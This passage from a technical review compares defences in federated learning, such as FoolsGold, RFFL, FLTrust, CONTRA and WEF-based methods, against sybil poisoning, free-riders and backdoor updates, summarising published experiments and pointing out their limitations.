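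Fung and colleagues' remedy is to also run Multi-Krum with f set to 1, which discards the one update farthest from its neighbours. They tested this on MNIST against simultaneous attacks by five label-flipping sybils and a lone attacker whose update points straight at the model the attacker wants.

| | FoolsGold alone | Multi-Krum alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 77.8% | 91.6% |
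| Attack success | 0.10% | 98.2% | 0.21% |

The attack success rate presumably refers to the sybils' attack, because it was close to zero with FoolsGold alone even though the lone attacker clearly reduced accuracy, to 69.9%. Multi-Krum alone did not stop the sybils because it was set to handle one bad client and there were six. Combining the two defenses handled both attacks and brought accuracy back to its normal level.

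This result is neat but covers one favourable case. Multi-Krum with f = 1 discards an update every round, even when there is no attacker, and with one class per client that update may be the only one from its class. Fung and colleagues report no run of the combination without the lone attacker. Two unrelated lone attackers would require f = 2, so the server would again have to guess how many there are, which FoolsGold was meant to avoid.

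### Sybils that know the algorithm

Sybils that train honestly on poisoned data produce similar updates. An adversary who knows how FoolsGold works can have them adjust those updates to be less similar, and Fung and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on MNIST.

Sybils can try to evade FoolsGold by adding noise to their updates in pairs that cancel out, which the parameter filter is meant to counter. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters, but its success rate was close to zero when the server compared fewer than 10% of them, chosen by importance. When the server compared only about 1%, honest clients began to look alike too, and accuracy fell. The soft version of the filter did about as well as the best cut-off.

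The filter works on MNIST, but the default runs left it off. Those runs produced most of the published results, and cancelling noise defeats FoolsGold in that configuration. MNIST is also an easy case for the filter because its images have black borders. Fung and colleagues did not run this attack on a deep network, where it is harder to tell which parameters are irrelevant. Noise can cause trouble even if it does not cancel. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) found that, on hospital records, a version of FoolsGold without the filter stopped identical sybils but failed once each sybil added its own random noise.

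In the other approach, the sybils keep their own copy of the history that the server keeps, compute how similar they look, and poison only when that similarity is below a threshold, M. Otherwise they send noise. A low threshold makes them harder to catch, but they also poison less often, so each has less influence. If they poison in a quarter of the rounds, it takes four of them to match one honest client who opposes the attack.

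Fung and colleagues found that, with two sybils and a server using the soft filter, FoolsGold caught the attack whenever M was above about 0.27. Below that, the sybils escaped detection, and the attack's success depended on how many of them there were. At M = 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each opposing honest client. Against plain averaging, the attacker only has to outnumber those clients.

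A factor of ten is worth having if accounts are expensive. But FoolsGold's threat model lets the adversary get around account checks, and the paper's most striking test has 990 sybils against one honest client. By the paper's estimate, an adversary of that size could ration its poisoned updates at M = 0.01 and still have far more sybils than it needs.

Fung and colleagues answer that the attacker cannot pick the best threshold without knowing how many honest clients there are or what data they hold. This is true, but an attacker with spare accounts can choose a low threshold and use more sybils than necessary. Their own chart shows that the extra sybils do not make the attack fail. The estimate itself seems to me the bigger uncertainty. It extrapolates from two sybils, and a larger group has more pairs that might happen to look alike, so the real number could be higher than ten.

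They suggest making the server less predictable, for example by comparing random subsets of the history or adding more information about the clients, but they tested neither idea. The conclusion of their 2020 paper lists coordinated attacks, including backdoors whose trigger is split among several sybils, as a case that FoolsGold does not handle well.

### How far the tests generalise

Weak evaluations are common in this field. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences. They found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a dataset the reviewers consider intrinsically robust, about 40% used only simple attacks such as label-flipping, and about half used IID data. A defence can look strong in such tests because the task was already hard to poison.

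By these standards, the FoolsGold experiments hold up fairly well. They use four datasets, including one of text and one of network traffic. Fung and colleagues designed attacks against their own method and published the ones that worked. MNIST's robustness is not much of a concern, since two attackers were enough to break the undefended model. Using single training steps doesn't make FoolsGold look better than it is, because Khan and colleagues found that this slower way of training gives attackers more time.

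The way the data was split limits the results. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey, finds that most studies use a single non-IID setting, usually a simple class skew on image data. This general finding closely fits FoolsGold's main runs, which gave each client one class. That is about the best case for a method that looks for similarity, because honest clients are then as different from one another as they can be. It is also close to the worst case for Multi-Krum and the median, so it exaggerates FoolsGold's lead over them. The split puts FoolsGold at a disadvantage in one respect, because when only one client holds each class, penalising an honest client by mistake can make the model lose a whole class. Fung and colleagues did vary the overlap between clients and report that FoolsGold still stopped the sybils, but that result concerns the attack success rate.

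The results also depend on the models tested. In a one-layer classifier, the output layer is the entire model, so the server sees a sybil's whole update. In SqueezeNet, the server compares under 1% of the parameters, and no test included an attacker who works mainly through the other layers. Both deep networks were also pretrained on a large photo collection and had to learn only ten faces, which is much easier than training from scratch.

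The federations tested were also small, with between 10 and 50 honest clients, all of which took part in every round. This setup reasonably represents a group of hospitals or banks but poorly represents a phone network with millions of clients.

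## How do free-riders fake an update, and what catches them?

A free-rider only needs the server to accept its fake update, so it has good reason to send a harmless one. A defence that looks for damage may therefore miss it.

### Fakes built from the shared model

A free-rider receives the shared model in every round and can build a plausible update from it and some random numbers. In the table, wₜ is the model the free-rider has just received and wₜ₋₁ is the one from the previous round.

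| Fake | Update the free-rider sends |
| --- | --- |
| Plain free-riding | 0 for every parameter |
| Random weights | A random value between −R and R for every parameter |
| Shrinking noise | σ · t⁻ᵃ · ε, where ε is normally distributed noise |
| Delta weights | wₜ − wₜ₋₁ |
| Noisy delta weights | wₜ − wₜ₋₁ + normally distributed noise |

Random weights look plausible only if R gives them about the same spread as honest updates. In tests on MNIST, Lin and colleagues found that the spread was noticeably smaller than that of honest clients with R = 0.0001, but nearly indistinguishable from it after round 10 with R = 0.001.

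Fraboni and colleagues analyse free-riders that disguise their updates with shrinking noise. The free-rider sets the noise level σ to the spread of the parameter changes between the first two models it received. It then lets the noise fade at a rate set by *a*, because honest updates also tend to get smaller as the model converges.

A cleverer fake is delta weights, where the free-rider submits wₜ − wₜ₋₁, the difference between the last two global models. Under the plain mean, this equals the average of all the updates from the previous round. Lin and colleagues point out that a server testing each update on held-out data would probably not catch the fake, because it doesn't make the model worse. Two free-riders using this method can be caught because they send exactly the same update. Adding noise hides the copying and restores some of the spread that is lost when many updates are averaged.

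### Why training still works

Fraboni and colleagues proved that plain free-riding does not stop the honest clients from getting the model they would have trained on their own. The reason is easy to see from the FedAvg formula. Let m be the share of all training examples that the free-riders claim to hold. Their updates are zero, so one round becomes:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1 − m) · (average update of the honest clients)

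Free-riders that claim a fifth of the examples shorten every step by a fifth, but the honest clients' updates still determine the direction in which the model moves.

The theorem is that the expected difference between the model trained with free-riders and the model trained without them goes to zero as the rounds go on. The proof assumes that FedAvg converges in expectation with the honest clients alone, and that each honest client's error is roughly quadratic in the parameters near that client's own best model. It also treats the randomness of stochastic gradient descent as normally distributed noise of constant size. Deep networks satisfy the quadratic assumption only approximately and locally, so the theorem is a better guide to late training than to early training.

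An expected difference of zero still allows any single run to end up somewhere else. The variance of the difference grows with m, and it goes to infinity as the honest clients' share of the claimed examples shrinks to nothing. A free-rider that adds noise of constant size φ contributes an extra term:

extra variance = m² φ² / (1 − (ε + m)²)

Here ε is close to zero when honest clients train for a long time between averages. If we ignore ε, a single free-rider that claims a sixth of the examples adds about 0.03 φ² to the variance, one that claims half adds 0.33 φ², and one that claims 90% adds 4.3 φ². If the free-rider's noise and the honest clients' noise both fade to zero, the variance does too.

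The experiments fit the theory. Fraboni and colleagues put one, five or 45 free-riders alongside five honest clients, on tasks that included recognising digits and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. With five free-riders, training was slightly slower. With 45, each step shrank to a tenth of its size, and the error was still falling when training ended. Accuracy on Shakespeare was still within the range of 30 runs with only honest clients, because accuracy on that task levels off early.

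### What FoolsGold does with each fake

Fung and colleagues did not design FoolsGold for free-riders, but its behaviour follows from its formulas.

An empty update does no direct harm, because any weight times zero is zero, but it may change the other clients' weights. A vector of zeros has no direction, so its cosine similarity is zero divided by zero, and the code needs a rule for this case. If the code sets the similarity to 0, the free-rider becomes the most distinctive client, and honest clients with similar data can lose all their weight when FoolsGold rescales the scores. This would not happen with one digit per client, because the honest clients would be distinctive too.

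Random vectors cause the same problem without any division by zero. The cosine similarity of two independent random vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.01 for the one-layer digit classifier, which has 7,840 weights. Free-riders that send random values therefore look more diverse than any honest client, and FoolsGold gives them full weight however many there are. Running totals do not help, because sums of independent random vectors are also nearly at right angles, while the totals of honest clients with similar data grow more alike. In the worst case, the server gives weight only to the noise.

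A single free-rider that sends delta weights will probably go undetected. Suppose ten honest clients hold one digit each, and their updates are equally long and at right angles to one another. The average of the ten has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, to each of them, which is below the 0.38 at which a client starts to lose weight. If the honest clients have similar data, the free-rider resembles all of them, but they also resemble one another. No client then stands out, so after rescaling they should all keep most of their weight.

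Lin and colleagues also expect FoolsGold to miss this fake, because it points in much the same direction as honest updates. FoolsGold penalises similarity, so that reason doesn't quite fit, but the conclusion seems right when there is only one copy of the fake.

Delta weights can do some damage if they get full weight under the printed version of FoolsGold. That version adds the weighted updates together instead of averaging them, so wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is a whole step of the model, and a free-rider that sends it back makes the model repeat its last step in full on top of the new one. The model would overshoot and keep swinging back and forth without settling. A careful free-rider would divide the difference by the number of clients.

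Identical copies have a similarity of 1, so their score and weight are 0. Free-riders can avoid this by adding noise to each copy. If the noise is q times as long as the copied part, the similarity between two copies is about 1 / (1 + q²), which falls to 0.38 when q is about 1.3. The running totals make this harder, but the copied parts add up only to the distance the model has moved since the start. Once the model stops moving, further rounds add only noise to the totals.

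### Paying clients in parameters

FoolsGold sends every client the same model, whatever the client's weight. Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL) bases the model each client receives on that client's score. In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, Xu and Lyu (2021) describe a server that keeps a reputation for each client and hides it from the clients. In every round, the server does the following.

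1. It rescales every client's update to the same length, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long one, and adds the updates together, weighted by reputation.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and this combined update.
3. It sets the client's new reputation to 95% of the old one plus 5% of the similarity. The reputations are scaled to add up to 1.
4. It permanently removes any client whose reputation is below 1/(3N), where N is the number of clients. This is a third of an equal share.
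5. It sends each remaining client part of the combined update, minus the client's own contribution. The client with the highest reputation gets every parameter. A client with half that reputation gets the half of the parameters with the largest changes.

In RFFL, each client adds what it receives to its own local update, so the clients end up with different models. RFFL is close to the opposite of FoolsGold, since it rewards a client for agreeing with the others.

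A simplified calculation shows how fast noise gets a client expelled. Ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.6 to the combined update, two free-riders have a similarity of 0, and all start with the same reputation. After rescaling, each round multiplies a free-rider's reputation by 0.95 / 1.25 = 0.76, so it falls below a third of its starting value in the fifth round. In Xu and Lyu's experiments, the server removed the free-riders within five rounds.

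Those experiments used MNIST, split evenly among ten honest clients with 600 images each. Two or eleven free-riders joined them and sent random values between −1 and 1. The table shows the accuracy that the honest clients' models reached.

| | 2 free-riders | 11 free-riders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 97% | 97% |
| RFFL | 91–94% | 92–94% |
| Multi-Krum | 57–64% | 41–52% |
| FoolsGold | 10–11% | 10% |

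FoolsGold did no better than guessing. Xu and Lyu attribute this to its assumption that honest updates are more random than the attackers', the failure derived above. That assumption may not be the only cause, because FoolsGold also scored about 10% on the same evenly split data with two label-flippers and no noise. The median scored 1%, well below the 10% a model would get by always naming the same digit, so its score looks more like a fault in the set-up than a fair result for the method.

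FedAvg, which has no defence, was the most accurate. Xu and Lyu attribute this to random values averaging out to zero. RFFL lowered the honest clients' accuracy by a few points, and a client that trained alone on its 600 images reached 91%. Unlike FedAvg, RFFL keeps the free-riders from getting the model.

Noise can sometimes do FedAvg more harm than this. In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) also used evenly split MNIST, with one free-rider among ten clients sending random values between −0.001 and 0.001. The shared model's accuracy never rose above 11%. Strangely, these much smaller values did much more damage, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. Their free-rider may have sent the random values as its whole model rather than as a change to the model, which would pull every parameter towards zero.

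Chen and colleagues also tested RFFL against delta weights in 40 settings, which covered five datasets, even and uneven data, and free-riders making up 10% to 90% of the clients. RFFL did not detect the free-riders in any of them. Its scoring rule makes this unsurprising, because a copy of the last combined update is likely to agree well with the next one.

A rule that rewards agreement also fails when the attackers agree with one another. Xu and Lyu tested RFFL with five honest clients and two, five or ten label-flippers. In almost all runs, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold, and only the label-flippers were left in the federation. Some runs had only two attackers, so attackers may not need a majority. The expelled clients kept training alone on their own data and never learned the wrong labels, which is why RFFL's accuracy figures for this attack look good.

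### Looking for odd-looking updates

Lin and colleagues look for anomalies, meaning updates that do not fit the general pattern. They began with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on all the clients' updates, it should rebuild typical ones well and unusual ones badly. But with one random-weights free-rider among 100 clients, it rebuilt the fake best of all. Lin and colleagues think the fake was easy to memorise because its values varied so little.

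They then tried DAGMM, an existing method that compresses each update with an autoencoder and rebuilds it. DAGMM fits a mixture of normal distributions to the compressed update and two measures of the rebuilding error, the distance and the angle between the original and the rebuilt update. It gives a high "energy" to updates that are unlikely under this mixture. DAGMM caught random weights, but it missed delta weights early in training when the server applied only a small part of the average update in each round, because this made the fake updates smaller too.

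These fake updates had an unusually small standard deviation, so Lin and colleagues added the standard deviation to DAGMM's inputs and called the result STD-DAGMM. In every test with a single free-rider, STD-DAGMM caught it, even when the free-rider had tuned its noise to match the honest clients' spread and DAGMM could not find it.

With 20 free-riders among 100 clients, no threshold separated them cleanly from the honest ones, and the results got worse as the proportion of free-riders rose. The experiments used only MNIST and a two-layer network, under the assumption that free-riders act independently and cheat in every round.

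Differential privacy adds noise to hide whether any one client took part, and some forms of it also let each client join only a random fraction of the rounds. This makes it easier to catch a free-rider that submits the difference between the last two models it received, because those models are several rounds apart and their difference is larger than a normal update. In that test, both DAGMM and STD-DAGMM found all 20 free-riders.

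### Counting which weights move

Chen and colleagues examine how a client trained rather than the update it submits. Real training changes some weights much more often than others, because different inputs activate different parts of the network. A free-rider can copy the result of training from the shared model, but it does not see the steps that produced that result.

WEF-Defense, named after the weight evolving frequency, has each client keep a counter for every weight in the second-to-last layer. After each pass through its data, the client calculates the average size of the changes in that layer and adds 1 to the counter of every weight that changed by more than the average. It sends the counters to the server along with its update.

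The server compares the clients' counters by distance, cosine similarity and average count. It turns each comparison into a normalised deviation, adds the three up, and flags every client whose total is within 0.05 of the highest. It then trains one model for the flagged clients and another for the rest, so the free-riders would not receive the honest clients' work even if the server mixed up which group was honest.

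Chen and colleagues measured the best accuracy that any free-rider's model reached during training. On evenly split MNIST, with three of ten clients sending delta weights, that was 98% with FedAvg, 88% with CFFL (a reputation method that needs a test set on the server), 79% with RFFL and 22% with WEF-Defense. In every setting, even with nine free-riders among ten clients, WEF-Defense identified free-riders sending random weights or shrinking noise in the first round and those sending delta weights in the third. On a dataset of traffic signs, free-riders with delta weights still got a model with about 35% accuracy, compared with 94% under FedAvg. They probably gained most of that accuracy before the third round.

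I see a problem with setting the threshold 0.05 below the highest deviation. The client with that deviation always exceeds the threshold, so the server flags at least one client in every round, even if all of them are honest. The main comparisons would not reveal this because they all included free-riders.

The counters are also the client's own report. A free-rider can make them up, and the defence depends on its doing so badly.

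### Free-riders that start out honest

A company may join a federation in good faith and stop training later, when its budget or priorities change. Nakamura calls such clients dynamic free-riders and shows that they defeat WEF-Defense, because it adds up the counters over all rounds and the honest counts from the early rounds hide the fake ones that follow.

In Nakamura's test, three of ten clients trained honestly for two rounds and then switched to free-riding. On MNIST, WEF-Defense had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.41 against four kinds of fake update. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged clients that are free-riders with the share of free-riders that get flagged. Using only the current round's counters raised the score against most fakes but left it at about 0.2 against delta weights.

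Nakamura also designed a better fake, which divides wₜ − wₜ₋₁ into as many small steps as there are passes through the data, adds a little noise at each step, and counts each weight's changes as an honest client would. A free-rider that instead jumps from the old model to the fake one in a single step can only invent crude counters, in which each weight changed either in every pass or in none. WEF-Defense was about as weak against the better fake as against ordinary delta weights.

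Both fakes come from models the server itself sent out, so in Nakamura's own defence, S2-WEF, the server makes the same fake and sees what its counters look like. In each round, the server follows these steps.

1. It computes the counters that a delta-weights free-rider would send, using the last two shared models.
2. It gives each client a score for how closely its counters match the simulated ones, and a second score for how far they deviate from the other clients' counters, as in WEF-Defense.
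3. It tries to divide the clients into two clusters based on both scores. If the clusters are not clearly separate, it flags nobody.
4. Otherwise it takes the cluster farther from the typical client and checks it against a threshold for each score. If at least half of the cluster exceeds either threshold, it leaves the whole cluster out of that round's average.

The deviation score catches noise, and the matching score catches copies of the shared model. The server evaluates each round separately, so a client's earlier honest updates do not protect it.

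Nakamura tested S2-WEF in 40 settings, combining four datasets, five kinds of fake update, and even or uneven data splits. In each setting, one of ten clients became a free-rider in the third round. S2-WEF's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.86 in the other. Against delta weights on unevenly split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, S2-WEF scored 0.98, while WEF-Defense, which uses only the current round's counters, scored 0. STD-DAGMM scored between 0.22 and 0.59 on evenly split MNIST. Nakamura suggests that these scores were low partly because STD-DAGMM had learned what honest updates look like from data that was divided differently. It would have the same difficulty in a real federation if the clients' data changed.

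S2-WEF is weaker on false positives. With no free-riders present, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of honest clients per round on a census dataset and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or nearly one client per round in a federation of ten. These errors changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but they would matter much more if flagged clients lost money or access.

S2-WEF excludes flagged updates from the average, but every client still downloads the same model. Nakamura leaves penalties to future work, so S2-WEF doesn't yet give free-riders a reason to stop. It also needs a majority of honest clients, because it uses the median client as its standard for normal behaviour. An adversary with enough sybils could shift that standard.

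Another gap is that a client with data could train honestly for a while, learn what its genuine counters look like, and then imitate them instead of training. Nakamura suggests picking a different layer at random for the counters, so that the client would have to prepare fakes for many layers, which at some point would take more work than training.

### A free-rider or an honest client with little data?

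WEF and S2-WEF look for signs that a client trained, whereas contribution estimates measure how much the client's work improved the model. An honest client with 50 examples can therefore look much like a free-rider in those estimates. Chen and colleagues found that uneven data also narrowed the gap between honest clients and free-riders under their own method. They suspect that some honest clients with poor data add little more than free-riders do.

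The simplest estimate is leave-one-out. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, uses it alongside the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Leave-one-out is the model's accuracy with everyone's updates minus its accuracy without client k's:

LOO(k) = v(all clients) − v(all clients except k)

Client k's Shapley value is the average rise in accuracy when client k joins, taken over every possible order in which the clients could join one at a time.

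Suppose clients A and B hold identical data, and either alone can raise accuracy from 10% to 90%. Client C is a free-rider that adds nothing. Removing any one client leaves accuracy at 90%, so all three get a leave-one-out score of 0, which does not distinguish the free-rider from the two useful clients. Under the Shapley value, A joins before B in half of the possible joining orders and gets credit for the 80 points each time, so A and B score 40 each and C scores 0.

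Honest clients with little data can be hard to tell from free-riders. Their true score is small but positive, while a free-rider's should be about zero, and random variation in training can easily be larger than the difference. Computing the exact Shapley value takes exponentially many training runs, so Pejo uses a fast approximation that skips contributions below a minimum size. This may round a small honest contribution down to zero.

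Some free-riders may even get a positive score, because delta weights repeat a step that helped in the previous round and may help again. The server would then credit the free-rider with other clients' work.

Both methods also require test data on the server. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, avoid this by measuring how varied a client's update is. They take the changes to the model's final layer as a matrix M with one row per class, compute the eigenvalues of M·Mᵀ, and scale them to add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these values p₁, p₂ and so on:

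S = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

A client with examples of many classes changes the final layer in many directions, so its eigenvalues are evenly spread and its entropy is high. A client with a single class changes the layer mostly in one direction, so its entropy is low. Ukaye and colleagues use this entropy as the client's weight in the average. On CIFAR-10 with different mixes of classes, the weights correlated at about 0.95 with the accuracy each client could reach alone. When the clients had the same mix but different amounts of data, the correlation fell to 0.81. A second version therefore combines the entropy with a measure of how well the client's update agrees with the shared one, which raised that correlation to 0.95. On a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, neither version's correlation exceeded about 0.4.

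Their free-rider test comes closest to the question of honest clients with little data. One of five clients had very few examples and duplicated them until its dataset looked as big as the average. Both versions usually flagged it in the middle and later parts of training, but they were less reliable at the start and sometimes flagged honest clients. Because this client trained on real examples, an honest client with the same few examples and no duplicates would send a similar update and would presumably be flagged too. The score can detect a client that contributes little, which is useful for dividing up rewards, but it can't show that the client lied.

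Ukaye and colleagues do not test a free-rider that sends noise. A matrix of random values changes the final layer about equally in every direction, so its entropy is close to the maximum. The version of their formula that uses entropy alone should therefore give it one of the largest weights. The agreement measure in the other version should lower the score of noise, but would not lower the score of a delta-weights fake, which is varied and agrees with the shared update.

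Even an accurate score depends on what the server measures. Pejo scored clients by their effect on accuracy, fairness between groups of people, stability under noisy inputs, and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. The four rankings were largely unrelated. A client that appears to contribute nothing to accuracy may still make the model more reliable, and expelling it as a free-rider would lose that benefit.

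Paying clients according to such scores creates another problem. Pejo cites Qi and Zhu (2024), who found that rewards based on the Shapley value can tempt participants to split up their data to earn more, at the expense of the shared model. A participant who does this by registering several clients is running sybils, even though all the data are real.

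## What other ways are there to weight clients against poisoning?

FoolsGold cuts the weight of clients that resemble one another too closely. Most other weighting rules cut the weight of clients whose updates stray from a reference for what a good update looks like. RFFL uses the clients' combined update as the reference. Other rules use an update that the server computes itself, the typical values among the clients, or the client's own past updates. An attacker who can get close to the reference, or move it, can defeat any of these rules.

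### CONTRA: similarity with a memory

*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021), a later rule, also flags similar clients as suspicious. It makes two changes to FoolsGold to suit larger federations, where the server receives updates from only a tenth of the clients per round and honest clients' data overlap.

The first change is to how the server measures similarity. It still compares the clients' running totals, but it uses τⱼ, the average of client j's k highest similarities, where FoolsGold uses only the highest. A chance resemblance to one other client therefore counts for less. The score is 1 − τⱼ, which the server rescales and puts through the logit function as in FoolsGold.

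A large k can hide a small group of sybils. If k is 5 and two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to everyone else, each has an average similarity of (0.95 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.35. Its score is 0.65, enough for full weight if some other client scores close to 1. Awan and colleagues suggest choosing k from an estimate of the number of attackers, which FoolsGold does not need.

The second change is a reputation rⱼ, which starts at 1. After each round the server lowers it by a small step if τⱼ is above a threshold and raises it by the same step otherwise. Reputation affects who gets to take part:

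pⱼ = C + C(1 − C) · rⱼ

Here C is the fraction of clients the server picks per round. With C = 0.1, pⱼ ranges from 0.10 for a client with no reputation to 0.19 for one with a reputation of 1.

Implementing the algorithm exactly as printed would cause two problems. Awan and colleagues call pⱼ a probability, but their server ranks the clients by it and takes the top ones. Clients that pass the test in the first round would then outrank those not yet picked, and the server would keep picking the same clients. The algorithm also includes FoolsGold's pardoning step but never recomputes τⱼ afterwards, so pardoning has no effect on the weights.

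Awan and colleagues tested CONTRA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and loan records, with 5% to 50% of the clients flipping labels. On MNIST, averaged over all settings, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with CONTRA and 77.4% with FoolsGold, compared with 90% without an attack. The attack success rate was 0.9% with CONTRA and 2.7% with FoolsGold. FoolsGold kept this rate below 8% in every setting, so CONTRA's main gain was in accuracy.

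CONTRA is still weak against a lone attacker. The attack success rate was 1.9% with 20 malicious clients and 8.4% with one. Adding Multi-Krum, which Fung and colleagues also did for FoolsGold, lowered the single-attacker rate to 2.7%. Awan and colleagues left the problem of sybils that add cancelling noise for future work.

### FLTrust: the server's own data

A lone attacker has no accomplices sending similar updates, so the server needs something else to compare the attacker's update with. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset of about 100 examples, called the root dataset. In every round, it trains the current model on this dataset, as a client would, to get its own update Δ₀. It then takes these steps:

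1. It gives each client a trust score, the positive part of the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own: TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)).
2. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own: Δ̄ᵢ = (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ.
3. It averages the rescaled updates by trust score: Δ = Σᵢ TSᵢ · Δ̄ᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ.
4. It multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds it to the model.

The server's own update sets the standard but does not enter the average.

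As an invented example, take a model with two parameters, a server update of (1, 0), and three clients.

| | Update sent | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client A, honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Client B, honest | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Client C, attacker | (−30, 40) | 50 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The plain mean of the three updates is (−9.4, 13.6), which comes almost entirely from the attacker. Under FLTrust, C has a cosine of −0.6, so it gets zero weight. The weighted average of the other two is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 1.4, or about (0.71, 0).

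An attacker who knows the rule would do better to send (0.6, 0.8), which earns a trust score of 0.6 and changes the result to (0.68, 0.24). The model still moves forward nearly as far, but it also drifts sideways. The sideways push is strongest when the attacker's update is at 45 degrees to the server's. No number of attackers can push the model backwards, because every update with a positive score has a component in the direction of Δ₀. The defence therefore depends on Δ₀ being right.

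Cao and colleagues removed parts of the rule one at a time on MNIST data split unevenly across clients. Counting negative similarities raised the error from about 5% to 90% under untargeted attacks. Without rescaling, an attacker who multiplied a backdoored update by 100 raised the error to 94%. A model trained on only the 100 clean examples had an error of 21%, so the clients' data still contribute a lot.

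Their main tests covered six datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. These are the test errors on CIFAR-10.

| | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Attack designed for trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

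Krum and the trimmed mean had an advantage because they were given the exact number of attackers. The attack in the last row assumes an adversary who can see every client's update and the server's, and who searches for the malicious updates that move the model furthest in the wrong direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. On most datasets the defence held against this attack with 40% to 60% of clients malicious. Elsewhere in the paper they report a limit of 90% for one version of MNIST.

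The trained model also provably stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum) and clients whose data come from the same distribution as the root dataset. Neither assumption holds for deep networks trained on non-IID data.

The root dataset is the weak point. Cao and colleagues skewed it by drawing a growing share of it from a single class. At 40%, the error on CIFAR-10 under the tailored attack had risen from 20% to 27%, and at 60% it was 68%. At 80%, the model did no better than random guessing even without an attack. The server therefore has to know roughly what mix of data its clients hold.

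Creating such a dataset may be easy for a phone keyboard, and Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard for this purpose. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *PoCQ* that it is harder for hospitals, because the records needed cannot leave the institutions that hold them.

### Distance from a line through the clients' values

Without clean data, the server must build its reference from the clients' own updates. The median and the trimmed mean do this, but they compute each parameter separately, so the final model can combine pieces from many clients. In *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2019) also judge each parameter separately, but then combine the judgements into one weight per client.

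For each parameter, the server sorts the K clients' values, plots them against their rank, and fits a straight line using the repeated median, a method that a minority of extreme values hardly affects. For each client, the server finds the median slope of the lines joining that client's point to the others. The median of these medians is the slope of the fitted line, and the server finds the intercept in the same way.

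A client's residual r is the vertical distance between its value and the line. The server divides it by the typical residual to get e, and turns e into a confidence c between 0 and 1:

e = r / (1.48 · M · (1 + 5 / (K − 1)))

c = min(1, 2 · √(2 / K) · √(1 − h) / |e|)

M is the median size of the residuals. h is the client's squared rank divided by the sum of all squared ranks, and it makes a small correction for points at the end of the line.

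Suppose five clients propose 1.0, 2.1, 2.9, 4.2 and 20 for a parameter. The line rises by about 1.1 per rank and passes through 5.15 at rank five, so the last client's residual is about 14.9. That client gets a confidence of 0.07, and the other four each get 1.

Adding up a client's confidence over all parameters would give it a weight, but an attacker could exploit that. It could train honestly, set a tenth of its parameters to huge values, and still keep about 90% of its confidence. Fu and colleagues therefore count a parameter more when the clients' confidence values for it vary widely:

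Wₖ = Σₙ cₖₙ · σₙ

Here cₖₙ is client k's confidence for parameter n, and σₙ is the standard deviation of all clients' confidences for that parameter. The server also replaces any value whose confidence is below a cut-off δ with the value on the line. It then averages the clients' models using the weights Wₖ.

The cut-off is loose. With ten clients and δ = 0.01, the setting used in the MNIST experiments, a parameter value can lie more than 150 typical residuals from the line before the server replaces it. An attacker that pushed only a few parameters almost that far would keep most of its weight. Fu and colleagues did not report testing this attack.

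Their strongest result comes from a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, with one client in ten sending a backdoored update in every round. Attack success was 9.7% with their rule, compared with 73% for the median, 85% for the trimmed mean and nearly 100% for FedAvg. The lowest possible score is probably about 10%, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. Fu and colleagues think their rule did better because weighting whole models preserves the relationships between parameters. Fewer than half the clients were attackers in all their experiments, and their proof covers only a one-parameter model with IID data.

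### Voting on the sign of each parameter

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, weight the parameters and leave the clients' weights alone. For each parameter the server looks only at whether each client wants to raise or lower it, and counts +1 or −1. The learning rate for parameter i depends on how lopsided the vote is:

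ηᵢ = η if |Σₖ sign(Δₖᵢ)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

The server multiplies the clients' average update by this rate. If ten clients vote 8 to 2, the sum is 6, which is above the threshold θ = 4, so the parameter moves as usual. If they vote 6 to 4, the sum is 2, which is below the threshold, so the parameter moves opposite to the average.

Reversing the step, rather than skipping it, helps to undo backdoors. Honest clients have little reason to change the parameters that detect a trigger, so their votes on those parameters should be split, while the attackers all vote the same way. The average then mostly reflects the attackers' updates, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction.

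Ozdayi and colleagues say that θ should be larger than the number of attackers in the round but no larger than the number of honest clients. This is possible only if most clients are honest, and choosing θ requires estimating the number of attackers.

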